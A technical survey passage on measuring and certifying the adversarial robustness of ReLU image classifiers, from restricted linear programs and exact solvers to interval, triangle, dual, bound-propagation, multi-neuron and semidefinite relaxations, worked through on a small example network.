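An exact solver spends most of its computation determining which ReLUs are on and which are off. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by searching only among inputs where every ReLU has the same state as at the starting image. The network is linear on that set, so a single linear program can find the nearest adversarial example in it. They call this a convex restriction because it keeps only a convex subset of the possibilities in the exact encoding. The program cannot rule out adversarial examples outside that subset.

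### The restricted program

The method first runs the network on the image x* and records the value z* that enters each ReLU. Of each either-or choice in the encoding, it keeps only the side that x* satisfies:

if z* ≥ 0: z ≥ 0 and h = z

if z* < 0: z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

The 2016 paper swaps the two output equations, printing h = z for a neuron that is off and h = 0 for one that is on. Under these equations, x* would violate its own constraints, because a neuron that receives 2 would have to output 0. The paper describes the region correctly elsewhere, so this is almost certainly a misprint and not an error in the experiments.

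Once the states of all earlier ReLUs are fixed, z is a linear function of the input, so each condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 restricts x to one side of a hyperplane. Together, these conditions define the linear region around x*. Many of them are redundant. In the paper's example of a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, two of the eight conditions are enough to define the region.

To save time the method looks for only one wrong label, the one with the second-highest score at x*. The linear program is then to minimise t subject to

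−t ≤ xⱼ − x*ⱼ ≤ t for every coordinate j,

the equations of the linear layers,

the conditions above for every ReLU,

and the target label scoring at least as high as every other label.

The smallest t is the estimate, written ρ̂, and the x that attains it is an adversarial example at that distance. If no point in the region gets the target label, the program is infeasible and ρ̂ is infinite.

Every solution is a computation that the network performs, so the adversarial example is genuine and ρ̂ is never smaller than ρ. It can be larger because the nearest adversarial example may lie outside the region or have a label other than the one the program targets. Suppose the correct label scores 5 and two rivals score 4 and 3, and that a change of one brightness level can cut the lead over the first rival by 0.1 and the lead over the second by 0.4. The second rival can catch up after a change of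 5 levels, but the program targets the first and reports at least 10. Solving one program per rival would remove this error but take nine times as much computation for digits.

The choice of region follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly. If that is right, it makes sense to search for them where the network is exactly linear. How much the method misses depends on how far the region extends compared with ε.

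### The two-ReLU network again

The example network has the margin m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1, with h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0, the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the linear region is −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. The margin there is 2x + 2, which ranges from 1 to 4. The linear program is therefore infeasible, although the true distance from x = 0 to a point with zero margin is 1.5.

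At x = 1.2 both ReLUs are on. The region is x ≥ 1, the margin is 12 − 8x, and the program returns x = 1.5 at a distance of 0.3, which is correct.

| Input | Region | True ρ | Estimate ρ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1.5 | infinite |
| 1.2 | x ≥ 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With these two inputs as the test set and a threshold of 1.5, the true adversarial frequency is 100% and the estimate is 50%. The true severity is (1.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.9, and the estimate is 0.3. The network therefore looks more robust than it is by frequency and less robust by severity. As with any attack, the estimated frequency is a lower bound on the true one, and an infeasible program does not rule out adversarial examples outside the region.

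### Adding constraints only as needed

A convolutional network has thousands of ReLUs, and each contributes an inequality to the program. Bastani and colleagues start with only the equations. They solve that smaller program, add the inequalities its solution violates, and repeat. A solution that satisfies every inequality is optimal for the full program, because adding the remaining inequalities cannot make a closer point feasible. In the worst case, the loop adds every inequality.

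In the example, starting from x = 1.2, the equations give m = 12 − 8x. The closest point to 1.2 is 1.2 itself, where the margin is 2.4, which violates m ≤ 0. Adding this constraint moves the solution to x = 1.5, where both ReLUs are still on, so the loop stops without using the ReLU inequalities.

On the linear region containing x = 0, the equations give m = 2x + 2, and adding the constraint m ≤ 0 moves the solution to x = −1. At that point x + 0.5 is negative, which violates the condition that the first ReLU is on. Adding this condition makes the program infeasible. The point x = −1 is not an adversarial example, since the network's actual margin there is 1.

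In many dimensions the intermediate solutions have a simple form when there is one rival. Let m* be the margin at x* and g its gradient there. Changing each coordinate by at most t can lower a linear margin by at most t·Σ|gⱼ|, so without the ReLU conditions the nearest point with zero margin is at distance

m* / Σ|gⱼ|,

and the way to reach it is to move every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the full amount against the sign of gⱼ. This is the direction of the fast gradient sign method applied to the margin, with exactly the step length needed. The region's walls can block that path, and then the program finds the shortest way that stays inside them, which need not follow the signed gradient.

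On the digit network in the experiments, the loop took about 1.5 seconds per image, while solving the program with all its constraints took over two minutes.

### Measurements on two image classifiers

The digit network was LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, with ReLUs instead of the original sigmoids. Bastani and colleagues compared their linear program with the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises the loss for a chosen wrong label plus a constant times the size of the perturbation. That attack uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient optimiser, and searches over values of the constant. Both methods targeted the label the network ranked second and took about 1.5 seconds per image.

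At ε = 20 brightness levels out of 255, the estimated adversarial frequency was 1.32% with the L-BFGS attack and 7.15% with the linear program. On 10,000 test images, that is about 130 failures versus more than 700. Both estimates are lower bounds, so the larger one is closer to the true frequency. The paper has no exact distances for LeNet, so the remaining gap is unknown.

The fast gradient sign method, with a step of 20 levels, found one adversarial example in the whole test set. One likely reason is that it always takes the full step. The linear program's adversarial examples were 12.4 levels away on average, and a step of 20 can easily overshoot because its direction is right only inside the linear region.

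The distances assume that pixels can take any real value, but image files store them as whole numbers. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding a perturbed image often restored the original label, so when they generated adversarial examples for training, they required the wrong label to outscore the others by at least 3. The definition of ρ̂ has no such requirement, so some of the failures counted in the 7.15% may occur only at pixel values that an image file cannot store.

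The other network tested was a 23-layer "network-in-network" classifier for CIFAR-10 with 91.31% accuracy. The program took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor. The estimated frequency was 61.5%, and the estimated severity was 2.82 levels. Rounding matters more here because it can shift a pixel by up to half a level, over a sixth of the average perturbation. The network was still clearly far less robust than LeNet. At the time, few people had measured the robustness of a network that large.

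### Fine-tuning, and the claim of overfitting

Bastani and colleagues also used each method to improve LeNet. They computed an adversarial example for every training image where the method could find one, added these to the training set and continued training at a lower learning rate. A further round repeated this with the updated network, always starting from the original images. They then measured every network with both methods:

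| Network | Accuracy | Frequency (L-BFGS) | Frequency (LP) | Severity (L-BFGS) | Severity (LP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| LP examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| LP examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

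Training on L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter as measured by L-BFGS, but by only 2.5% as measured by the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that this network had overfitted to the L-BFGS attack. The evidence for this is good, because each failure the linear program finds is a real adversarial example (up to rounding). The retrained network therefore fails on at least 6.97% of images, regardless of its L-BFGS score, which is barely below the 7.15% found for the original network.

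They also conclude that their training made the network more robust in general, but the evidence for this is weaker. The network trained on LP examples is much better by the LP measure but slightly worse by the L-BFGS measure, at 1.12% against 0.99% for the network trained on L-BFGS examples. Each network does better when measured by the method that produced its training data. The improvement from 1.32% to 1.12% is consistent with their conclusion, but it amounts to about 20 images in 10,000, which could be chance.

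A lower LP frequency also does not necessarily mean greater robustness. Training could push the nearest adversarial examples just outside the linear region, shrink the region, or make some label other than the second-ranked one the easiest to reach. In each case the program would find fewer failures while ρ stayed the same. The 5.03% is also a lower bound, and the experiment gives no upper bound on the true figure.

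The wrong label also had to lead by 3 in the LP training examples but by only 0.15 in the L-BFGS ones, because L-BFGS found significantly fewer examples when the required lead was larger. Examples further beyond the decision boundary may be better training data. Separating this effect from that of the search method would require also training on LP examples with a lead of 0.15.

The small drop in LP severity, from 12.4 to 11.7, does not necessarily mean that training made any image easier to attack. The average would also fall if training fixed the milder failures and left the others at their old distances. In that case, the fixed failures must have averaged about 14 levels.

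On CIFAR-10, one round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6%, raised the severity from 2.82 to 3.88 levels, and reduced accuracy to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues thought that substantial progress on such networks would need new techniques.

### Crossing into neighbouring regions

A single linear region also proves a modest lower bound on robustness. The label cannot change until a perturbation reaches either the region's boundary or a point where another label ties with the correct one. In the example, the nearest such point to x = 0 is the boundary at −0.5, so ρ ≥ 0.5. The linear program does not compute this bound because it searches only for a misclassified point.

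Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, extended the bound across as many regions as necessary. Their algorithm, GeoCert, uses the fact that two neighbouring regions always meet along a complete face of both. For all but exceptional choices of weights, crossing a shared face changes the state of exactly one ReLU, so GeoCert can find the region on the other side by switching that ReLU.

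GeoCert keeps a list of walls sorted by their distance from the starting input, and treats the decision boundary inside a region as another wall. It repeatedly takes the nearest wall from the list. If that wall is a decision boundary, its distance is ρ and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert computes the distances to the walls of the region on the far side and adds those walls to the list. Computing each distance takes one linear program in the ℓ∞ norm and one quadratic program in the Euclidean norm.

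From x = 0 in the example the search goes as follows:

| Nearest wall | Proved so far | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| x = −0.5 | ρ ≥ 0.5 | both ReLUs off, margin 1 everywhere |
| x = 1 | ρ ≥ 1 | both ReLUs on, decision boundary at x = 1.5 |
| x = 1.5 | ρ = 1.5 | a wrong label |

The stopping rule is safe. Suppose an adversarial example were closer to the starting input than the nearest wall on the list. The straight line from the input to the example would have to leave the explored regions through a wall at least as close as the example. That wall would be on the list, which contradicts the assumption that every wall on the list is farther away than the example.

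At every step of GeoCert, the distance to the current wall is a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so stopping early still gives a usable result. A bisection search with an exact solver also narrows the range step by step, but Jordan and colleagues point out that the usual version cannot reuse work from one query in the next.

The running time depends on how many regions lie closer than the nearest adversarial example. There can be exponentially many, and each can have as many walls as the network has ReLUs. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance U, GeoCert can ignore everything farther away. A quick test then discards most walls that miss the ball of radius U, and any ReLU that is stable within the ball contributes no wall. Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the scores can change, let the search start from a lower bound above zero and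 steer it towards promising regions. Jordan and colleagues report tighter lower bounds than earlier methods gave within a moderate time limit.

### Exact distances as a neutral judge

For LeNet, both methods used to measure robustness had also supplied training data. Exact distances favour neither method, and Carlini and colleagues used them to evaluate an attack and also Mądry and colleagues' defence, which trains networks on PGD examples. Carlini's team took ten MNIST images with nine wrong labels each and ran the solver Reluplex on all 90 combinations, for both an ordinary network and one of the same design trained with the defence.

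The solver finished on both networks for 35 combinations. For these, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The gradient attack that supplied the starting points gave 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so it estimated the improvement closely even though it overestimated both distances. In this case the defence had moved adversarial examples farther away, not just made them harder for one attack to find.

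The 35 combinations, however, leave out the hardest searches. Over all 90, using the best known distance where the solver ran out of time, the averages are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Both averages are upper bounds, so the true factor could be higher or lower. The direction of the effect is clear, but a precise factor from ten images on a network with 72 hidden neurons is weak evidence about larger networks. Carlini and colleagues argue that small-scale proofs are useful mainly for exposing weak defences, because a defence that fails on large networks will probably also fail on small ones, where a solver can reveal the failure.

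The exact solutions also helped to explain how attacks fail. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it tended to do badly for others. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact adversarial examples were 21% to 47% closer to the original than the attack's. A small step from the original image towards the exact solution was enough to make gradient descent converge to it, so the attack's search was accurate once it started in the right direction.

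Carlini and colleagues also measured distance in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels. Reluplex accepts only ReLUs and linear constraints, so they wrote each absolute value as

|d| = ReLU(2d) − d.

This adds 784 ReLUs to a network that has 72. On the ordinary network the solver finished only 6 of the 90 searches.

Exact distances can also be used to test verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes exact distances with a MILP, then runs verifiers at radii below and above them. At 0.999 times the exact distance, several verifiers reported adversarial examples that do not exist.

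### Distributions of exact distances

The frequency at one ε uses very little of the information in a set of exact distances. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used complete verifiers to compute the distance for each image and studied the whole distribution. They began with 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are often used in verification research and were not adversarially trained. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly, which gave 2,301 pairs of network and image.

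For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399 and recorded the largest ε with a proof of robustness and the smallest with an adversarial example. Ordinary bisection can be slow here because one query near the true distance can block the search for an hour, the time limit per query. They therefore ran two queries at once, at different radii. An adversarial example at the smaller radius makes the other query unnecessary, and so does a proof at the larger one. On the training images, this took about 12 queries and nearly two hours per image on average, compared with 2.7 hours for plain bisection. Running eight queries in parallel cut the time to 1.2 hours but used more than twice as much total processor time as running two. One linear program took 1.5 seconds in 2016, though on different networks and machines, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much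 longer the exact method takes.

In return, the distances are nearly exact. A timeout or lack of memory left a gap wider than the grid spacing in only 61 of the 2,301 cases.

The distributions show that changing ε can reverse the ranking of two networks. On the training images, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified images at ε = 0.012 and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. The second network had the highest median distance of all twelve, yet it looked less robust than the first at ε = 0.012, a value common in earlier studies.

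An image that is hard to attack on one network is not always hard to attack on another. Bosman and colleagues measured the rank correlation between networks' distances on the same images, where 1 means that the images rank in the same order on both networks. It averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and was as low as 0.13. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the network. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that on MNIST the distributions usually also differ significantly between classes, so a network can do much worse on one digit than its overall frequency suggests.

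For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the distances are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If they are, a modest sample is enough to estimate the chance of a very small distance on a new image. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a test on about 100 images can easily miss a departure from the curve, especially among the smallest distances, which matter most and for which there are few data. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) does not depend on the shape of the distribution. It uses learning theory to calculate how many sampled inputs one must check for local robustness to support a guarantee about unseen inputs.

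Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, turn the distribution into a single number. They object that frequency and severity both require someone to choose ε, and propose choosing a tolerable failure rate σ instead, for example 5%. The robustness margin is then the distance ε_σ with

Pr[ ρ < ε_σ ] = σ.

If the distances are log-normal and their logarithms have mean a and standard deviation b, the margin at σ = 5% is about e^(a − 1.645·b). In Kielhöfer and colleagues' experiments, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took about 100 images with this formula and at least 200 when the quantile was read directly from the data.

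A failure rate is easier to discuss with people outside the field than a distance in pixel space, but the choice of rate can still change which network ranks higher. The two invented networks from the discussion of frequency and severity have distances of 3, 5, 28, 31 and 40 for A and 15, 17, 18, 18 and 35 for B. B is better if one failure in five is acceptable, with a margin of 17 to A's 5, but A is better if two in five are acceptable, with a margin of 28 to B's 18.

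Exact distributions are much harder to obtain for networks with adversarial training, convolutional layers or colour images. Bosman and colleagues tried all three, using the GPU-based verifier α,β-CROWN for the larger networks. The table gives results for test images, including some from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. An image is "unsettled" if a query failed to finish at a radius between the largest one proved robust and the smallest one with a known adversarial example. The gap is the average distance between those two radii.

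| Network | Training | Unsettled images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 5% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD | 35% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 76% | 0.012 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 98% | 0.037 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | PGD | 85% | 0.029 |

The smallest possible gap is 0.002 on MNIST and 0.004 on GTSRB, so only the fully connected MNIST networks have distances that are close to exact. After adversarial training, their distributions shifted clearly towards larger distances, for both the least and the most robust images. Most of the distributions also stopped being log-normal, so the estimate of the robustness margin that needs less computation is no longer justified for those adversarially trained networks.

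Adversarial training also made verification slower. On the fully connected MNIST network in the table, PGD training led to 59 times as many timeouts. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, no query finished for 62% of the test images, and Bosman and colleagues left that network out of their analysis. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, however, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the ordinary one. The studies differ in network size, solver and training details, and neither isolates the cause.

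## Proving robustness with relaxed constraints

The linear program on one linear region searches a smaller set than the exact encoding allows. A relaxation does the reverse. It enlarges the set of possible computations until the set is convex, and a solver minimises the margin over this larger set. If F is the set of computations that the network can perform on the perturbation ball, and R is any set that contains F, then

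min of m over R ≤ min of m over F,

because every point of F is also in R. A positive minimum over R therefore proves robustness. A minimum of zero or less proves nothing, because the point that attains it may combine neuron values that no single input produces. Running the network on the x in the solution occasionally exposes a real adversarial example.

### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron and discards everything else. If z = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b and each hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then z lies between

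L = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive wᵢ) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative wᵢ)

U = b + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over positive wᵢ) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over negative wᵢ),

and the ReLU's output lies between max(0, L) and max(0, U). One pass through the layers gives a lower bound on the margin, for little more computation than running the network twice.

The example network has h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1. For ε of 1 or more around x = 0, h1 can be as low as 0 and h2 as high as ε − 1, so

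m ≥ 2·0 − 10(ε − 1) + 1 = 11 − 10ε.

This proves robustness for every ε below 1.1, while the true distance is 1.5. The bound is loose because it combines h1 = 0, which requires x ≤ −0.5, with h2 = ε − 1, which requires x = ε. No input satisfies both, but interval bounds don't capture the fact that the two neurons depend on the same x. In deep networks, these impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

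### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L).

On a plot of h against z, the relaxed constraints enclose a triangle with corners (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between L and U, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Stable neurons keep their exact linear equations. A MILP solver begins with this same linear relaxation if it uses the same L and U.

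The triangle keeps each h tied to its z, and therefore to x. When the solver minimises the example's margin, only the lower limits on h1 and the upper limit on h2 matter:

m ≥ 2·max(0, x + 0.5) − 5(ε − 1)(x + ε)/ε + 1.

For ε between 1 and 5/3, the right-hand side is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals 1 − 5(ε − 1)(ε − 0.5)/ε. This minimum is positive up to ε ≈ 1.32.

At ε = 1.4 the linear program's minimum is −0.29, although the network is robust and its true smallest margin is 0.8. At ε = 1.6 the minimum is −1.06, and adversarial examples do exist. In both cases the solver returns x = −0.5, where the network's actual margin is 1, so neither the sign of the minimum nor the solution shows whether the network is robust.

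The triangle shrinks as L and U move closer together. Ehlers therefore starts from interval bounds and tightens them with the linear program. For each variable, the solver finds the smallest and largest values that satisfy both the relaxation and the condition for a wrong output, here m ≤ 0. The new bounds give smaller triangles, and the procedure can be repeated. In the example at ε = 1.4, the condition m ≤ 0 confines x to values between −0.7 and 0. But then x − 1 is negative, h2 is 0 and the margin is at least 1, so no adversarial example exists.

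In the example, one round of tightening is enough at every radius below 1.5. For an image classifier, each linear program tightens the bounds much less, because the condition m ≤ 0 hardly restricts any single pixel. Each round also needs two linear programs for every neuron.

### Certificates from the dual problem

Solving a large linear program for each image and each rival label takes too long for many purposes. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, avoided the solver by working with the dual problem. A dual solution assigns a non-negative weight to each inequality so that the weighted inequalities add up to a lower bound on m. The best weights give the minimum of the linear program, and any other valid weights give a lower but still correct bound.

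At ε = 1.2, for example, the upper limit on h2 is (x + 1.2)/12. Take these three inequalities with these weights:

7/6 times h1 ≥ 0

5/6 times h1 ≥ x + 0.5

10 times h2 ≤ (x + 1.2)/12.

The two inequalities for h1 add up to 2·h1 ≥ 5x/6 + 5/12. The one for h2 gives −10·h2 ≥ −5x/6 − 1. Adding these and the constant 1 cancels x and leaves m ≥ 5/12, which proves robustness. Anyone can check this arithmetic without trusting the program that chose the weights. With other weights, x usually does not cancel, and the bound uses the worst value of x in the ball.

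Duality also makes it safe to stop early. A dual method that stops before finding the best weights gives a value that is too low, so it may fail to certify a robust input but will never certify one that isn't robust. A solver that minimises the margin directly may stop at a value that is too high, which can't be used to certify robustness.

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the whole program has the form of a second network, almost identical to the one that computes gradients by backpropagation. One backward pass through it produces a bound. The only free variable for each unstable neuron is a number α between 0 and 1. They set α = U/(U − L) instead of searching for the best value, because this makes the backward pass linear. They obtain L and U by applying the same method to each neuron, one layer at a time. The method is fast enough that networks can be trained on the bounds.

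### Passing linear bounds back to the input

The same calculation has a description that needs no duality. Replace each unstable ReLU with one line below it and one line above it:

α·z ≤ h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L), with α between 0 and 1.

The margin starts as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For a lower bound, substitute the lower line for each h with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each h with a negative one. The result is linear in that layer's inputs, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution back to the input gives a vector g and a number d such that

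m(x′) ≥ g·x′ + d for every x′ in the ball,

so the margin is at least g·x* + d − ε·Σ|gⱼ|, where x* is the original input. This takes only matrix operations, which run quickly on GPUs. Each neuron needs its own pass to find L and U, so for layers of a given size the work grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues point out.

They also showed that many apparently different verifiers perform this calculation and differ mainly in the lower line. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, and Wong and Kolter's method choose α so that the lower line is parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically identical, usually set α to 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This gives α = 1 if U is greater than −L and α = 0 otherwise. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced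 CROWN, reported larger certified distances than Fast-Lin and extended the method to smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

In the example at ε = 1.2, the input to h1 lies between −0.7 and 1.7. Substituting the two lines gives

m ≥ (2α − 5/6)·x + α, and so m ≥ α − 1.2·|2α − 5/6|.

| Method | Lower bound on m at ε = 1.2 | Proves robustness up to |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 1.10 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −1 | 1.10 |
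| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.4 | 1.00 |
| Linear bounds, α = U/(U − L) | 0.008 | 1.21 |
| Linear bounds, best α | 0.417 | 1.32 |
| Triangle linear program | 0.417 | 1.32 |
| Exact | 1 | 1.50 |

The smallest-area rule sets α = 1 here because 1.7 is greater than 0.7, and this choice certifies a smaller radius than intervals do. The rule sets α for each neuron separately, without accounting for how the margin depends on that neuron.

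α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats every α as a parameter and improves the bound by gradient ascent. In the example the bound is 3.4α − 1 when α is below 5/12 and 1 − 1.4α when α is above it. Starting at α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves to 0.86, 0.72 and 0.58. At 0.58 the bound is 0.19, and the search can stop there because every α gives a valid bound. The best value, α = 5/12, corresponds to the weights in the dual proof above. For fixed L and U, the best choice of all the α's always attains the minimum of the triangle linear program, so α-CROWN can approach that minimum without an LP solver.

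### The single-neuron barrier

No method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex set can prove a higher lower bound than the minimum of the triangle linear program, because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

Taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem does not avoid the barrier either. The dual moves the equations that link neurons into the objective, which leaves a separate minimisation of a linear function over each neuron's ReLU graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, which here is the triangle, so the dual's bound is no tighter than the triangle relaxation's.

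Salman and colleagues measured how much the barrier matters in practice. For each image, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, then one more for each rival label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that are misclassified or not robust. The MILP column gives the range that an exact solver established within a one-hour limit, and the last two columns give upper bounds.

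| Training | ε | MILP | Triangle LP, all bounds optimised | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the fast bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the PGD-trained network, the best possible single-neuron relaxation failed to certify at least 27% of test images that the exact solver proved robust. Replacing the fast bound with the full linear program removed about ten percentage points of error but left most of the gap. On the network trained on the fast bound, the relaxation is nearly exact. The barrier therefore depends on both the relaxation and the network, and training can almost eliminate its effect, as Salman and colleagues also point out.

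The full linear program also increased the proved distances only slightly, leaving most of the gap to the PGD distances, though that comparison used only ten images per dataset. Salman and colleagues computed each neuron's bounds from the layers before it. They did not test a possible improvement from Ehlers, which assumes a wrong output and tightens the earlier bounds accordingly.

A very simple function already defeats the triangle. The larger of two numbers x and y is

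max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that no other ReLU network for this function does better on every box of inputs. Near a suitable point on the line x = y, each ReLU in such a network is either stable or switches exactly on that line. They showed that a single ReLU plus a linear term can then replace the whole network without loosening the bounds, and the single ReLU gives loose bounds, as above. Yet the exact bounds are easy to compute, because max(x, y) increases in both inputs and evaluating it at two corners of the box is enough.

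The restrictions are milder for networks with one input. Baader and colleagues proved that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by some ReLU network with exact triangle bounds. No ReLU network has exact interval bounds for even a function as simple as |x|. Most classifiers have hundreds of inputs or more, so the result for two inputs is the relevant one.

### Inequalities that join neurons

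At ε = 1.4 the false solution in the running example has h1 = 0 and h2 ≈ 0.13. The network can never produce this pair, since h2 is positive only when x > 1, and h1 is then above 1.5. The inequality

h2 ≤ (4/19)·h1

holds for every x in the ball, with equality at x = 1.4, where h2 = 0.4 and h1 = 1.9. It rules out the false solution and gives m ≥ 1 − (2/19)·h1. Since h1 is at most 1.9, the margin is at least 0.8, which is its exact minimum. An inequality of this kind is a cutting plane: every real computation satisfies it, but the relaxation's current solution does not. Verifiers can also add cutting planes during a complete search.

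Some cutting planes involve only one neuron but treat its inputs separately. For max(x, y) with h = ReLU(x − y), the inequality h ≤ 1 − y holds throughout the box and gives y + h ≤ 1, the exact upper bound on the maximum. The triangle cannot express this inequality because it relates h only to the difference x − y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used such inequalities in two verifiers. The faster one, which propagates bounds without an LP solver, outperformed the strongest possible method within Salman and colleagues' barrier.

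Other verifiers bound groups of neurons in the same layer jointly, as was done for h1 and h2 above. The exact convex hull of a group becomes slow to compute as the group grows, and a wide layer contains many groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the hulls instead. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. Xu and colleagues report that an incomplete version of their layer-by-layer verifier proves more cases than PRIMA in 44.6% less time.

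In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) ask whether a few joint inequalities would be enough. They choose two or three unstable neurons in one layer, using a score adapted from the rules complete verifiers use to pick which neuron to split on. They then bound sums and differences of the neurons' outputs, corrected for their inputs. Two neurons give 4 combinations of signs, three give 20 and four would give 72. To find a valid constant for each combination, they compute a bound for every on/off case of the chosen neurons and keep the weakest.

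They added this step to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and ran 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks with a limit of 235 minutes each:

| Bounds computed before the search | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 |

On one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the numbers were 33, 98 and 0 out of 100. Computing joint bounds everywhere used up most of the time limit. The ranking was different on a network with multiplication and softmax layers, where joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. Plain DeepPoly was usually faster on easy queries. The experiment provides good evidence for choosing neurons selectively within Marabou, but it used two-core machines and Shmuel and Katz's own version of the all-neuron method, so it doesn't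 show how the approach compares with PRIMA or GPU verifiers.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation links all the neurons at once. It starts from the quadratic encoding, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0. Let v be the vector containing the number 1, the inputs and all the ReLU outputs, and let P = v·vᵀ be the matrix of all products of two entries of v. The quadratic constraints are linear in the entries of P, but the constraint P = v·vᵀ is not convex. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker, convex constraint that P is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Any matrix of the form v·vᵀ satisfies this, because wᵀPw is then the square of w·v.

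*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) applied a semidefinite relaxation to ReLU networks of any depth. Earlier relaxations gave loose bounds on networks not trained for them, but this one gave useful guarantees on three networks whose training objectives were unrelated to it.

The semidefinite relaxation is not always tighter than the triangle relaxation. In the running example at ε = 1.2, the quadratic constraints with x² ≤ 1.44 give a lower bound of about −0.83, compared with 0.417 from the triangle. The solution has h2 ≈ 0.25, but interval bounds limit h2 to 0.2, so adding the neuron bounds as constraints would tighten the relaxation. These bounds matter even more in deep networks. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe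 tight bounds on the hidden neurons as critical for semidefinite relaxations, but obtaining them with the same relaxation takes too much computation.

The main obstacle is the size of P, which has a row and a column for every neuron, so it has 100 million entries for a network of 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation handles millions.

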